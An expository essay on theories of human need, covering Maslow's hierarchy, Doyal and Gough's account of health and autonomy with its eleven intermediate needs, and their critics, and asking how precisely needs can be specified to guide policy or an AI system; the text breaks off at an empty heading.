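# Theories of Human Need as a Basis for Specifying Values: Maslow, Doyal and Gough, and Their Critics

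## What a need is, and what a target built on needs must settle

A need is something a person must have to reach an end or avoid a harm, whether or not the person wants it. Theories of human need try to identify the needs that everyone shares. In 1943 the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed a ranking of human motives that became known as the hierarchy of needs. In 1991 the philosopher Len Doyal and the social policy scholar Ian Gough published *A Theory of Human Need*, which treats needs as conditions for avoiding serious harm. Other writers have listed needs without ranking them, and critics have objected that what people need depends on their culture.

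The word also has a long history in public policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, a needs-based approach shaped global work on poverty in the 1970s and early 1980s, until policymakers turned to the rival idea of capabilities (roughly, what a person is able to do and be). In 1987 the Brundtland Commission, a United Nations body, defined sustainable development as development that meets the needs of people now and leaves later generations able to meet theirs. Gough (2014) points out in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* that the commission's report never explains what needs are. A ministry following the definition would have to decide for itself what counts as a need. The practical question is whether theories of need can settle this precisely enough for a government or an AI system to act on.

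### The form of a need claim

Claims of need share the form "A needs X to bring about Y," where A is a person, X is a thing and Y is a result. Speakers often leave out Y. If someone says "Mary needs a hat," we can ask what for, and the answer might be that she wants to avoid sunburn.

A statement of this form means that X is necessary for Y, whether or not Y matters. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but that gives nobody a reason to hand him one. The British political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1965 that if every claim of need is shorthand for a claim about means and ends, then only the ends matter morally and "need" deserves no special attention. Barry accepted that in some core cases the context narrows the ends to a small range, such as health, but he thought the interesting questions would still be about the ends.

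David Wiggins, another British philosopher, replied that some claims of need are complete without a stated purpose, such as the claim that a baby needs a clean diaper. He distinguished an instrumental sense of "need", in which the purpose can be almost anything, from a categorical sense, in which the word's meaning already fixes the purpose. In the categorical sense, people need whatever they must have to avoid harm.

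Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, doubts that "need" has two senses. He compares "Hillary needs water" with "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" and argues that the verb means the same thing in both. He draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's analysis of "must", on which a "must" sentence describes what is true in every relevant possibility that satisfies some standard. The standard varies with the context and might be morality, the laws of nature or the rules of an election. If "needs" works this way, the claim about water is weightier than the claim about delegates only because of the standard behind it. If that standard is the avoidance of harm, harm explains why the need matters. Fletcher thinks this refutes the more ambitious theorists, who hold that need is a fundamental moral concept that can't be analyzed in other terms.

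This dispute matters less to anyone writing a policy than it might seem, because on either view someone still has to say which harms count. Wiggins makes avoiding harm part of the meaning of "need", while Barry and Fletcher would have the speaker name the end separately. Doyal and Gough specify which harms count by defining serious harm as fundamental disablement in pursuing one's own vision of the good.

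### Chosen ends and harm to the person

The philosophers Wiggins, Harry Frankfurt and David Braybrooke all distinguish between needs that serve whatever end a person chooses and needs whose frustration harms the person. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, calls the need for a match to light a cigarette a goal need and the need for a toothbrush a welfare need. One object can meet both kinds of need, since making breakfast is usually both something a person intends to do and something that keeps her going.

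Wiggins offers the most exact test of need. A person needs X if she has X in every realistically possible future in which she escapes harm. These futures are the ones possible from now on, given the laws of nature and what is economically and politically feasible. Wiggins grades needs by how bad the harm would be, how urgently someone must act to prevent it, how entrenched the need is (how little it can change) and how easily something else could replace X. He calls a need "vital" only when the harm is grave, the need is entrenched and X has hardly any substitute.

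Colton finds cases that Wiggins's test gets wrong. Suppose someone wakes up in the desert at sunset, dressed in shorts and a T-shirt, with a dangerously cold night ahead. A large campfire, warm clothes, or a dune buggy to drive to safety would each save him. Because he could survive without any one of them, the test counts none of them as a need, only something very general, such as a means of keeping warm or getting away. Risk is also a problem for the test. A person who skips a vaccination could realistically come to no harm, so the test implies that she doesn't need the vaccine, though most of us would say she does. Colton proposes instead that a person needs X if her life would go worse in a particular way without X than with it. A second version of his account covers cases where X only lowers the danger.

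The correction about risk is important for policy because much of public health protects people against things that may never happen. The desert case is less damaging, because theorists of need commonly distinguish a need from its satisfiers, the objects, activities or relationships that meet it. The stranded man needs warmth, and the fire and the clothes are satisfiers. A relief agency can only hand out satisfiers, so it has to know both the need and what meets it.

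Frankfurt sorts needs by their relation to desire. Some exist only because of a desire that the person could give up, as when a collector needs one more stamp to complete a set. Others depend on a desire the person cannot give up, such as an addiction. Still others do not depend on desire, such as a sick person's need for medicine. Frankfurt argues that going without harms people only in the last two cases, and that only these needs have a moral force that mere desires lack.

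In *Meeting Needs* (1987), Braybrooke distinguishes adventitious needs, which come with a particular project, from course-of-life needs, which people typically have whatever their projects. A guitarist's need for new strings is adventitious, while her need for rest is a course-of-life need. Braybrooke identifies course-of-life needs by asking what people must have to be able to act as citizens, parents, householders and workers. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh reads him as holding that meeting needs ought to be the primary goal of social policy, and that the relevant roles are those the society approves of. Limiting the roles this way looks like a weakness wherever a society approves of few roles for some of its members.

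### The diabetic and the smoker

A woman with undiagnosed diabetes who has never heard of insulin does not want it, and would not ask for it in a survey or buy it in a shop. She still needs it, because without it she will come to serious harm. Gough uses the diabetic to show that claims of need and claims of preference are true for different reasons. Whether she needs insulin depends on her body and on what insulin does, whereas whether someone prefers Bowie to the Beatles depends on that person's attitudes. Wiggins described the contrast as between "the way the world is" and "the workings of my mind".

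The smoker is the reverse case. He wants a cigarette, knows that he wants it and will pay for it, but it damages his health. On a simple reading, he has a want and no need. Frankfurt's account complicates this, because a smoker who cannot rid himself of the craving suffers without cigarettes. Metapsychology's *The Philosophy of Need*, a review of a collection of essays, reports the philosopher Garrett Thomson's suggestion that a fundamental need must be inescapable, and that a need fails this test if it rests on a desire the person would be better off not having. By that standard, the cigarette is not a fundamental need. The addicted smoker may still need something else, most plausibly help with withdrawal.

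The line between needs and wants also seems to move over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions refrigeration, central heating and internet access, which people once regarded as nice to have and now widely regard as needs. A skeptic may suspect that a need is only a desire that society has come to expect everyone to satisfy. The distinction between needs and satisfiers partly answers this suspicion, since a refrigerator can be a new way of meeting an old need for safe food. The distinction helps less with internet access, because the older need is harder to name.

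### Why Gough prefers needs to preferences

Most economists judge policies by how far people get what they prefer. Braybrooke wrote his book partly against their complaint that preferences could do everything the concept of need does, and do it better. Gough also argues against these economists. He says orthodox welfare economics rests on the principles that individuals are the best judges of their own interests and that private preferences should decide what an economy produces.

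He begins with what people know. Someone who does not understand or accept climate science may form preferences about energy and travel that work against her own interests. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others have also found that people reason badly under uncertainty even when they have the facts.

Preferences also adapt to circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen has described how deprived people come to accept their situation and want less. A government that measured welfare by satisfied preferences could therefore conclude that people who had stopped hoping for much were doing well. Gough sees the same mechanism among the affluent, whose desires rise with their incomes and leave them no more satisfied. Markets and other institutions also help form people's tastes, so judging those institutions by those tastes would be circular.

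Wants have no natural limit either. In standard economic theory, a person may tire of one good, but a larger bundle is always better than a smaller one. The theory also does not distinguish between wants by how serious they are. In an example Gough borrows from the philosopher Henry Shue, a starving child's wish for water and an epicure's wish for more seasoning are both simply preferences, which differ in how much money each person can spend on them.

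His last complaint is about people who do not yet exist. They make no choices, so nobody can observe their preferences. The economist Robert Solow concluded that the present generation owes them the capacity to be as well off as people are today, but not any particular thing.

Gough argues that needs avoid each of these problems. They are objective, as the diabetic case illustrates. People can meet them fully, since extra nutrition improves health only up to a point, and vitamins A and D become harmful in large amounts. Meeting one need does not make up for leaving another unmet, since more schooling does not feed someone who is starving. And as long as human biology stays roughly as it is, future people will need water, nutrition and shelter, even if no one can predict how they will grow their food.

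The argument about future people is the hardest to rebut. A planner in 2026 knows almost nothing about what people will like in 2126, but a good deal about what their bodies will require. The claim that needs have a limit is weaker. Gough concedes that in health care huge sums can buy marginal improvements, and that education and economic security raise the same problem to a lesser extent. Because needs cannot replace one another, an official cannot treat better schools as making up for hunger, but she also has no rate at which to trade one against the other when the budget will not cover both.

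The philosopher James Griffin raises a further objection. He imagines a group of scholars who must choose between exercise equipment, which would serve their health, and an extension to their library, which they value more. A rule that always put needs before wants would give them the equipment, and Griffin finds that odd. The objection is weaker if the scholars are already healthy enough, because Gough's standard requires only that everyone reach a sufficient level and leaves room for preferences above it. If their health is poor, the objection stands, and it connects with the familiar charge of paternalism. Evidence that people sometimes misjudge their own interests does not show that officials judge those interests better.

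### Five things to settle

Value specification means stating what an institution or machine should aim at or protect, precisely enough to guide its actions and judge them afterwards. For a government, the statement might be a statute, a budget formula or an eligibility rule. A caseworker should be able to use it to decide whom to help, and an auditor to check whether she did. For a machine, it might be a numerical objective, a set of written instructions or a developers' test of the system's outputs. An AI system that allocates food parcels "according to need" might interpret the phrase sensibly, but its operators cannot check this unless they have said what counts as need.

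*Medical need and health need* warns that where the term "medical need" stays vague, well-resourced groups find it easier to get their claims accepted as medical needs, and weaker groups lose out. In parts of the United Kingdom, family doctors can prescribe help with energy bills to patients who have certain lung conditions. A heated home is a medical need if the term covers whatever medical institutions could address, but not if it covers only what medicine alone can treat. The article rejects the narrow definition for wrongly assuming that medicine should always be the last resort. It also separates medical needs, which are defined by the part medicine plays in meeting them, from health needs, which directly concern a person's health. It concludes that definitions cannot settle whether insurance or public care should cover medical needs, health needs or only needs that are both, and that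 this is a political question.

A target is determinate, in the sense that someone could act on it and others could check the result, when it settles five things:

- The list sets out which needs count. It might include nutritious food and clean water, and leave out any particular dish.
- The threshold is the level at which a need counts as met. For one woman it might be food that provides 2,000 kilocalories a day.
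- The priority rule determines which shortfall to reduce first when resources will not cover them all. A relief agency with a single truckload might supply people who live on 1,000 kilocalories a day before people who live on 1,500.
- The measure is the evidence used to tell how far someone falls short. Field workers might record what each household eats in a week, or they might weigh the children.
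- The authority is whoever has the power to decide the other four and to revise them. A health ministry might set the food standard after it has heard from nutritionists and from the families who will eat the food.

Settling one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose the woman whose threshold is 2,000 kilocalories can get only 1,500. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her as having a claim to the missing 500. If the threshold were bare survival, her claim might shrink or vanish. If the measure covered vitamins as well as energy, 500 kilocalories of sugar would no longer satisfy her claim. A relief agency also could not decide from the figure of 500 alone whether to feed her before her neighbor. The measure must also distinguish present shortfalls from needs that people have in general. Everyone needs sleep, but a man who has just slept a full night has no claim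 on a spare bed.

The authority is the easiest of the five to overlook, because a claim of need sounds like a statement of fact. *A taxonomy of social need*, which examines how social services assess need in practice, treats "X is in need" as a value judgment that X is in a certain state, that this state conflicts with society's values, and that it therefore ought to change. An expert's standard may then change with the expert's view of how much money the service should spend. This is in tension with Gough's claim that needs are objective, though the two are partly compatible. Physiology can establish what 1,500 kilocalories a day will do to a particular body, but not who should pay for the other 500. Gough himself wants disputes over how to meet needs to draw on both expert knowledge and the experience of the people concerned.

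## Maslow's hierarchy: needs as ranked motives

Maslow's hierarchy is the best-known ranking of human needs. Maslow meant it to explain what people want, which is a different question from which needs a government should meet first. He based *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943) mainly on clinical experience. He complained that the field had very little sound data, and he offered his theory as a framework for future research.

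### The five sets and what lies outside them

Maslow sorts what he calls the basic needs into five sets of goals. The physiological needs include food, water, sleep and sex. He thinks it useless to list them all, because the list grows the more finely one describes them. The safety needs are for protection from dangers such as assault and extreme temperatures, and for an orderly, predictable world. He sees them most clearly in children, who can be terrified by a quarrel between their parents. Healthy adults in a peaceful society show them only mildly, for instance by buying insurance or preferring a job with tenure.

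The love needs are for friends, a partner, children and a place in a group, and they include giving love as well as receiving it. The esteem needs are for self-respect based on real achievement and for the respect of other people. Self-actualization is the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming. One person might pursue it by raising children well, another by painting or inventing. Maslow wrote, "What a man can be, he must be." He admitted that psychologists knew little about self-actualization, because few people in his society had met the other four sets of needs.

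Maslow also names conditions that people must have before they can meet any of these needs securely, including freedom to speak, freedom to seek information, justice, fairness and honesty. He regards these conditions as almost ends in themselves, and thinks people react to losing them much as they would to a direct threat to the needs.

More tentatively, Maslow added desires to know and to understand, though he had evidence for these only in intelligent people. He also noticed that people often pursue knowledge at great risk to their safety, which is awkward for a theory in which safety takes priority over most other needs.

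### The starving man

Prepotency is Maslow's term for the power of an unmet need to dominate a person's motivation and override the needs above it. His example is a dangerously hungry man who dreams about food and thinks about nothing else. The man's intelligence, memory and habits all go toward getting food, and he loses interest in whatever will not help him eat, such as poetry or American history. He imagines utopia as a place with plenty of food, and believes that with food guaranteed for life, he would never want anything more.

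Maslow thinks the hungry man is mistaken. Once he eats regularly he begins to want safety, and once he feels safe he misses friends and family, perhaps forgetting that he sneered at love when he was hungry. Maslow concludes that "a satisfied need is not a motivator." He says a well-fed man has hunger only in the sense that a full bottle has emptiness. Maslow therefore uses "need" only for a present shortfall and not for what people need in general.

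Maslow also warned against treating the starving man as typical. He wrote that extreme hunger was rare in the United States, and that an American who said "I am hungry" usually meant that he had an appetite. He thought psychologists had exaggerated the role of hunger partly because they did so much of their research on rats, which have few other motives.

### How far the order bends

Maslow reports that most of the people he had worked with seemed to have these needs in roughly this order. He then describes seven kinds of exception. Some people seem to value esteem above love, and he thinks this is usually because they believe a strong, confident person is more likely to be loved. Some innately creative people keep creating even though their basic needs are unmet. Long deprivation can also extinguish a need. A person who has been unemployed for years may be content for life with enough to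 eat, and an infant starved of affection may permanently lose the desire for it.

People can underestimate a need that has long been satisfied. Those who have never gone hungry, for instance, tend to think food unimportant. Maslow's example is a man who gives up his job to keep his self-respect. After starving for six months or so, he may be willing to take the job back even if it means losing his self-respect.

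Maslow concedes the most in the remaining two exceptions. He claims only that a person deprived of two needs will want the more basic one, not that the person will act on that want. He also accepts that people with strong ideals may sacrifice everything for them. He suspects that such people can bear deprivation because they had their basic needs met early in life, above all in the first two years. So if a hungry woman gives her bread away, Maslow can reply that she wanted the bread more but acted on something else. Exceptions this broad make the ranking hard to test. They also prevent an official from working out what people want most just by watching what they do.

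The levels overlap. Maslow supposes, using figures he calls arbitrary, that the average citizen is 85 percent satisfied in physiological needs, 70 percent in safety, 50 percent in love, 40 percent in self-esteem and 10 percent in self-actualization. A higher need emerges gradually as the one below it is met. If need A is only 10 percent satisfied, need B may not be visible at all. When A reaches 25 percent, B may have emerged by 5 percent, and when A reaches 75 percent, B may have emerged by 90 percent. A woman could therefore feel the need for companionship almost in full while a quarter of her need for safety remained unmet. Maslow never explains what full satisfaction would consist of, so the percentages only illustrate his idea.

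Maslow claims that people share these needs more widely than they share their conscious desires, which differ between societies as much as clothes and tastes in food do. He does not claim that the classification holds for all cultures. In a footnote, he says he does not know whether the desire for independence and freedom is universal. He thinks someone who has known real freedom will not easily give it up, but he cannot say whether this is true of a person born into slavery.

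### The pyramid and the later summit

Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard (2019), in *Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?*, trace the pyramid image of Maslow's hierarchy to management writers. Maslow's paper does not contain a pyramid, and they found no sign in his publications, diaries and archived papers that he ever drew one. Douglas McGregor presented the hierarchy in a 1957 address at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warning his audience that he was overgeneralizing and leaving out important qualifications. A reprint without the warning or any reference to Maslow then went to all 30,000 members of the American Management Association.

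In the same year, in a book on human relations in business, Keith Davis drew the needs as steps up to a peak, where an executive in a suit raises a flag. The earliest true pyramid that Bridgman and colleagues found is in a 1960 article by the consulting psychologist Charles McDermid. He advised managers to use it when adjusting pay to get "maximum motivation at lowest cost."

When the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman interviewed the three researchers for Scientific American's *Who Created Maslow's Iconic Pyramid?* (2019), however, he told them that a former student remembered Maslow showing a slide of the pyramid in a course at Brooklyn College. Maslow had moved to Brandeis University by 1957, so the slide would probably be older than McDermid's drawing. A single recollection is weak evidence, but it leaves some doubt about who drew the first pyramid.

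Bridgman and colleagues would prefer a ladder to a pyramid as a picture of Maslow's hierarchy, because a climber has hands and feet on several rungs at once and can go down as well as up. The pyramid's horizontal lines suggest that a person finishes one level before starting the next, which Maslow denied. Bridgman and colleagues go too far, though, in blaming McGregor for the idea that a satisfied need no longer motivates, since Maslow asserted it himself in 1943.

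Maslow also changed his mind about the top of the hierarchy, and in his last years he came to think that the highest need was self-transcendence, meaning devotion to something beyond oneself, such as other people or a spiritual life. According to Scientific American, he also wondered in those years whether some people were genetically more likely than others to reach self-actualization, though he seems never to have developed the idea. If he had been right, no government could have kept a promise to bring every citizen to the top.

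### Six weeks with the Siksika

In the summer of 1938 Maslow spent six weeks on the reserve of the Siksika, one of the four tribes of the Blackfoot Confederacy, in southern Alberta. Lawrence (2025), in *Blackfoot Education*, argues that what Maslow learned there can be read as the basis of his theory, a more cautious claim than the popular one that he took the hierarchy from the Blackfoot. Maslow had come to study dominance and deviance, but he found a generous community that cherished its children. He estimated that 70 to 80 percent of the Blackfoot were more secure than the most secure 5 percent of his own society. By 1942 he was publishing on security, self-esteem and motivation, and Lawrence takes this change of subject as evidence that the visit influenced him.

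In *Reconsidering Maslow and the hierarchy of needs from a First Nations' perspective*, Bear Chief, Choate and Lindstrom (2022) draw on interviews with Siksika Elders and on Maslow's papers. They accept that Maslow's visit to the Siksika probably made his outlook more humanistic, but they deny that the hierarchy represents Blackfoot knowledge. The Elders describe a circle with the child at the center, surrounded by a community that must meet all the child's needs at the same time. In their view, a child is already self-actualized at birth, whereas in Maslow's theory adults have to work toward self-actualization.

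Lawrence agrees that Maslow's framework differs from the Blackfoot one, so the dispute is about how much the Blackfoot influenced him. Kenneth Feigenbaum and Rene Anne Smith think that other researchers have overstated this influence, and Lawrence objects that skeptics rely almost entirely on non-Blackfoot sources. The change in Maslow's research may also have had other causes. Bridgman and colleagues recount that a parade of veterans in December 1941, as the country went to war again, moved him to devote his life to a psychology that would serve peace. A fire at Red Crow Community College destroyed most of the records that two leading researchers on Maslow's visit had used. His stay with the Siksika and his admiration for them are well documented, but the evidence does not show that he got his ranking of needs from them.

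### The case for the hierarchy in policy

The best reason for a government to take the hierarchy seriously is its account of what deprivation does to people. A starving man will get little from a library or a job-training course. Feeding him frees his mind for other things, which makes the government's other spending on him more useful. Officials can also use the hierarchy to predict which services people will take up. They would not expect a man sleeping in a doorway to enroll in a painting class before he has a bed. Maslow also hypothesized that security in the first two years of life helps people withstand later hardship. If he was right, money spent on infants may benefit them for decades.

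Maslow also gives a reason to count needs beyond food and shelter, comparing a lack of love with a lack of vitamins. Nobody accuses a physician of imposing values by treating scurvy, and Maslow thinks nobody should accuse someone who treats a lack of love, because both conditions make people ill. He adds that the causes of such illness ultimately lie outside the individual, which would make loneliness and humiliation public problems, as hunger is. He therefore defines a good society as one that lets its members' highest purposes emerge by satisfying all their prepotent needs.

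Maslow thought people could not meet their needs securely without free speech, so he listed it as a precondition rather than as a higher need that could wait until the lower ones were met. A government that promised food now and free speech later therefore could not cite him in its defense.

### From wanting first to supplying first

What people want first is not necessarily what a government should supply first. Treating the two as the same assumes that the strength of a want reflects the importance of meeting it, and several of Maslow's own cases count against that assumption. A man who is content with enough to eat after years of unemployment has no strong desire for anything else, so a ministry that followed his desires would only feed him. A person born into slavery may not want freedom, but that would hardly make freedom a low priority. Sen raised the same problem about preferences,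 and it recurs here because prepotency is a fact about what people desire.

People can also want something too strongly. Maslow remarks that a frightened person's need for safety may take the form of a search for a protector, "or perhaps, a Fuehrer." The distinction between needs and satisfiers covers that case, because the person needs safety and a dictator is a bad way to provide it. The distinction helps less with Maslow's compulsive patients, who try to arrange their lives so that nothing unexpected ever happens. Their wish for safety dominates everything else, yet fully meeting it would probably do them no good.

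Other needs produce no want. The woman with undiagnosed diabetes needs insulin but has no appetite for it, although Maslow cites research suggesting that appetites are a fairly good guide to what the body lacks. His claim that satisfied needs stop motivating people causes a similar problem. If a city funded only the needs its residents currently felt, it would neglect the waterworks until people were thirsty.

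Even where wants are a good guide for one person, they do not settle whom to help when people lack different things. Suppose a city can pay either for larger school lunches for children who are slightly underfed or for a refuge for women whose partners beat them. Maslow ranks food before safety, but his ranking describes what one person wants when she lacks both, and here the children lack food while the women lack safety. To choose, the city has to compare how badly each group will suffer without help, and many people would put the refuge first.

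A defender of the hierarchy could add the premise that leaving a lower need unmet generally does more harm than leaving a higher one unmet. This is plausible in extreme cases, since starvation kills and a lack of esteem usually does not. But harm then justifies the order, so the order will change whenever the relative harms do. Maslow believed that infants deprived of love may permanently lose the capacity for it. If so, affection for a neglected baby could matter more than a better diet for an adult who already eats adequately.

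Maslow's best argument for treating needs as claims on society is his comparison with vitamins, which also depends on harm. The comparison does not support his ranking of needs. When he asks who is to say that a lack of love matters less than a lack of vitamins, he implies that the two may matter equally, although he places love two levels above the physiological needs. At the end of the paper, he lists questions he had no space to address, including the problem of values and the relation between what people desire and what is good for them.

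### The parts of a target the hierarchy supplies

Maslow comes closer to supplying the list than any of the other four parts of a determinate target. His five sets of needs are a useful reminder that people need more than food and shelter, but they are too broad to budget for, and he declined to itemize even the physiological ones. He gives no threshold beyond saying that a need must be "fairly well" satisfied before the next one becomes dominant. His priority rule only predicts what a deprived person will want, so a government would need a separate moral argument to allocate money by it.

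He offers no measure either, and he gives a reason to distrust the obvious one, asking people what they want. He thought basic needs are often unconscious, so a desire for an ice cream cone might really be a desire for love. The comparison with a physician suggests that he would trust clinicians to recognize an unmet need, but he does not discuss who should decide what society then owes the patient.

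## Doyal and Gough: needs as conditions for avoiding serious harm

Maslow's comparison of needs with vitamins depended on harm, and Doyal and Gough, in *A Theory of Human Need*, base their whole theory on it. They argue that all people have objective needs for health and autonomy and a right to the optimal satisfaction of both, and they compile social indicators to compare how well countries meet these needs. They reject Maslow's approach because he sought to explain what drives people, whereas they want to identify goals that everyone has reason to pursue.

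In *Lists and thresholds*, Gough restates the argument in steps. It starts from two beliefs that he and Doyal think anyone who wants to improve human welfare must accept. The first is that social conditions can seriously harm people, and that societies can change those conditions. The second is that a society becomes less just as the amount of serious harm and suffering in it increases.

### Serious harm and participation

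Doyal and Gough define serious harm as fundamental disablement in pursuing one's own vision of the good, "whatever that vision is," whether raising children, serving God or winning chess tournaments. Serious harm is different from unhappiness or anxiety. A chess player who loses a final may be miserable but can enter again next year, whereas a stroke that destroys her concentration harms her seriously even if she stays cheerful.

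Doyal and Gough also describe serious harm as impaired participation in social life, because they think people achieve their goals, including private ones, through successful interaction with others in the past, present or future. A chess player needs opponents and someone to teach her the game, and even a hermit relies on language and skills he learned from others as a child. People also discover what they are capable of by interacting with others. Doyal and Gough conclude that everyone's most basic interest is to take part in some form of life "without serious arbitrary limitations."

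The two descriptions usually cover the same injuries, but not always. A girl who wants to study may live in a village that expects her to marry at sixteen and run a household. She may take a full part in village life and still be unable to pursue the life she would choose. The hermit depended on others mostly in the past, so cutting him off from society now may not hinder him. A welfare office that measured harm only by participation would worry about the hermit and overlook the girl. Doyal and Gough could object that the village limits her arbitrarily, but they would then need a standard for what is arbitrary.

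### What any action requires

Doyal and Gough next draw on Immanuel Kant, who was not writing about need but held that people can act, and answer for their actions, only if they have the physical and mental capacity to do so. That capacity requires at least a living, working body and the competence to deliberate and choose. Doyal and Gough point out that this is true of any action in any culture. They infer that physical survival and personal autonomy are the most basic human needs, because people must meet them to some degree before they can achieve anything else they value.

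Doyal and Gough have a good reply to Barry, who thought a need matters only as much as the end it serves. Health and autonomy serve almost any end a person could have, so an official can promote them without first deciding which ends are worthwhile. This is useful in a country whose citizens disagree about how to live.

Doyal and Gough name physical health as the basic need, on the ground that poor health usually interferes with the manual, mental and emotional abilities that daily tasks require. Survival alone is too little to count as the need. In Gough's example, a car accident victim in a deep coma on life support survives but can do nothing.

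The Kantian argument alone does not show that a man with tuberculosis needs better health, because he can still deliberate, choose and act, and so meets Kant's conditions. To show this, Doyal and Gough have to return to participation and point out how the disease limits his work and family life. Participation is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much impairment is serious. Doyal and Gough set the standard at an optimum, well above the least a person can live on.

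### Autonomy of agency and critical autonomy

Autonomy of agency is the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. A person uses it when she forms an aim, works out how to achieve it and checks her beliefs against the evidence. In Doyal and Gough's account, how much autonomy she has depends on her mental capacity, her understanding of her culture and her opportunities to act.

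Gough says it is hard to define the minimum mental capacity precisely, because every action involves some reasoning. He instead gives six marks of a person with at least minimal autonomy:

- She has the intellectual capacity to form the aims and beliefs common to her way of life.
- She has enough confidence to want to act and to take part in social life.
- She sometimes does take part, by consistently forming aims and beliefs and communicating with others about them.
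- She perceives her actions as her own and not someone else's.
- She understands the practical limits on what her actions can achieve.
- She is capable of taking responsibility for what she does.

The marks are most useful for recognizing when something has gone wrong. A severely depressed man may lose the confidence to act, and a woman with psychosis may believe that someone else is moving her limbs. Doyal and Gough cite evidence that depression disables people in similar ways across cultures, through hopelessness, indecision, a sense of futility and a lack of energy. Gough concedes that they did not treat the problems of measurement systematically. A clinician could use the six marks to identify a crisis, but not to judge whether a mildly anxious man has enough confidence.

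Understanding one's culture includes universal skills, such as learning a language in early childhood, and local ones, such as knowing how to address an elder or file a tax return. To learn these skills, people need teachers who encourage them to inquire and keep learning. They also need opportunities to do the things that matter in every society, which Doyal and Gough base on Braybrooke's roles of parent, householder, worker and citizen. A trained nurse whose country bars her from paid work has the mental capacity and the cultural understanding but lacks the opportunity to take up the role of worker. A minimum is hard to set for opportunities too, because even the most oppressed people make some choices, such as how to spend an hour in the prison yard.

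Critical autonomy is the further ability to compare cultural rules, reflect on those of one's own culture, work with others to change them and, as a last resort, move to another culture. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's own desires and preferences, but Doyal and Gough count this capacity as part of autonomy of agency because they think people everywhere do this. They equate critical autonomy with having both freedom of agency and political freedom. Oppressed people often think very critically about their society, but a dissident who understands a dictatorship well still lacks critical autonomy if she isn't free to campaign against it.

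Gough (2003), in the working-paper version of *Lists and thresholds*, lays out the theory in a diagram with one side headed "participation" and the other "liberation." The liberation side adds education about other cultures, civil and political rights, rights of access to need satisfiers, and political participation. A government that aims at critical autonomy must therefore do much more than one that aims only at autonomy of agency.

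In a study of Bangladesh, Gough and his co-authors concluded that people always achieve autonomy within institutions, which means they depend on one another for it. Gough rejects the reading that the theory is about self-sufficient individuals, though its emphasis on autonomy can make it sound that way.

### From two basic needs to eleven intermediate needs

A finance ministry cannot budget for "health and autonomy" without knowing what promotes them. In *A Theory of Human Need*, a review with the same title as the book, the British philosopher Kate Soper (1993) argues that a more abstract theory of universal needs will meet fewer objections but be less help in designing a welfare service. If theorists add detail, critics can accuse them of mistaking their own culture's idea of the good for everyone's needs. Soper admires Doyal and Gough for recognizing and confronting this dilemma.

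Doyal and Gough look for properties that different satisfiers of the same need have in common. Rice, bread and cassava all supply calories, and a given group of people needs a certain number of calories a day wherever it lives. A yurt looks nothing like an apartment block, but both can keep out the weather and disease-carrying pests. Doyal and Gough use the term "universal satisfier characteristics" for the properties of goods, services, activities and relationships that promote health or autonomy in every culture. They also call these properties intermediate needs, because the properties connect the two basic needs to the specific things that meet them in a given place.

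Relief work shows why it helps to separate these levels. In *Conceptualising Human Needs and Wellbeing* (2007), the development scholar Des Gasper discusses a study of humanitarian emergencies which found that agencies often confuse "these people need food" with "these people need food aid." An agency that makes this mistake may ship grain to a region where cash or jobs would have worked better.

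Doyal and Gough sort the universal satisfier characteristics into eleven intermediate needs. Six mainly promote physical health: nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, a safe workplace, a safe physical environment, safe birth control and childbearing, and appropriate health care. The other five mainly promote autonomy: a secure childhood, significant primary relationships, physical security, economic security and appropriate education. Doyal and Gough set the threshold for each need at what they call the minopt, the smallest amount that yields the optimum level of health or autonomy.

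Doyal and Gough base their list on evidence from the natural and social sciences about what causes health and autonomy, and on anthropological evidence about how people live in different societies. The list can change as this knowledge grows, and Gough, in *Sufficiency as a Value Standard*, describes it as "not necessarily a final list." Its openness to revision and wider evidence are advantages over Maslow's five sets.

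Doyal and Gough admit that the grouping is partly arbitrary. More headings would make the list less ambiguous but harder to take in as a whole. The ambiguity becomes a problem when an official has to place a particular item. Gough claims, for example, that sleep, rest and free time are all part of the list, but none of the eleven headings mentions them. Sleep might belong under health care, housing or a safe workplace. A labor inspector who wanted to know whether a factory's night shifts leave a need unmet would have to write a more detailed list first.

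### Why sex is not on the list

An intermediate need must promote health or autonomy in every culture, and it must be something people cannot do as well without. How common it is does not matter. Maslow counted sex among the physiological needs, but Doyal and Gough leave it out because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without sexual relationships.

The test is harder to apply consistently than this example suggests. Some people also live healthy and autonomous lives without using birth control or bearing a child, yet safe birth control and childbearing are on the list. Retired people have no use for a safe workplace, which is also listed. Doyal and Gough could read these items as conditional, so that anyone who bears a child needs to do so safely and anyone who works needs a safe place to work. But then it would seem that anyone who has sex needs protection from infection. That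 protection might fit under health care, but so might safe childbearing, which is listed separately.

A better reason to treat the cases differently is how bad the harm is for the people exposed to it. Unsafe childbirth can kill a woman, whereas celibacy need not damage anyone's health. Doyal and Gough use a different test, which depends on whether everyone is exposed to the harm.

### What a society must keep going

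Nobody can meet these needs alone. Doyal and Gough follow Braybrooke in naming four preconditions that every society must maintain to survive and flourish over long periods: production, reproduction, cultural transmission and political authority. Production supplies the satisfiers for these needs. Reproduction includes having, raising and socializing children. Cultural transmission passes on and renews a society's shared understandings, and political authority upholds its rules.

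Doyal and Gough keep the preconditions separate from the needs, because needs belong to individuals and preconditions to societies. This makes it possible to judge an institution by what it does for people. Gough would judge an economy by whether it produces enough of the goods that reduce unmet need, and by how well households and communities turn those goods into health and autonomy. Gross domestic product measures neither, because it does not distinguish need satisfiers from luxuries. If a country built more yachts and nothing else changed, its gross domestic product would rise, but its people's needs would be no better met.

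The separation also makes it harder for rulers to pass off their own power as a need of their subjects. A ruler could still claim that everyone's needs can't be met without his regime, but an auditor could test that claim by looking at his subjects' health and autonomy.

### From duties to entitlements

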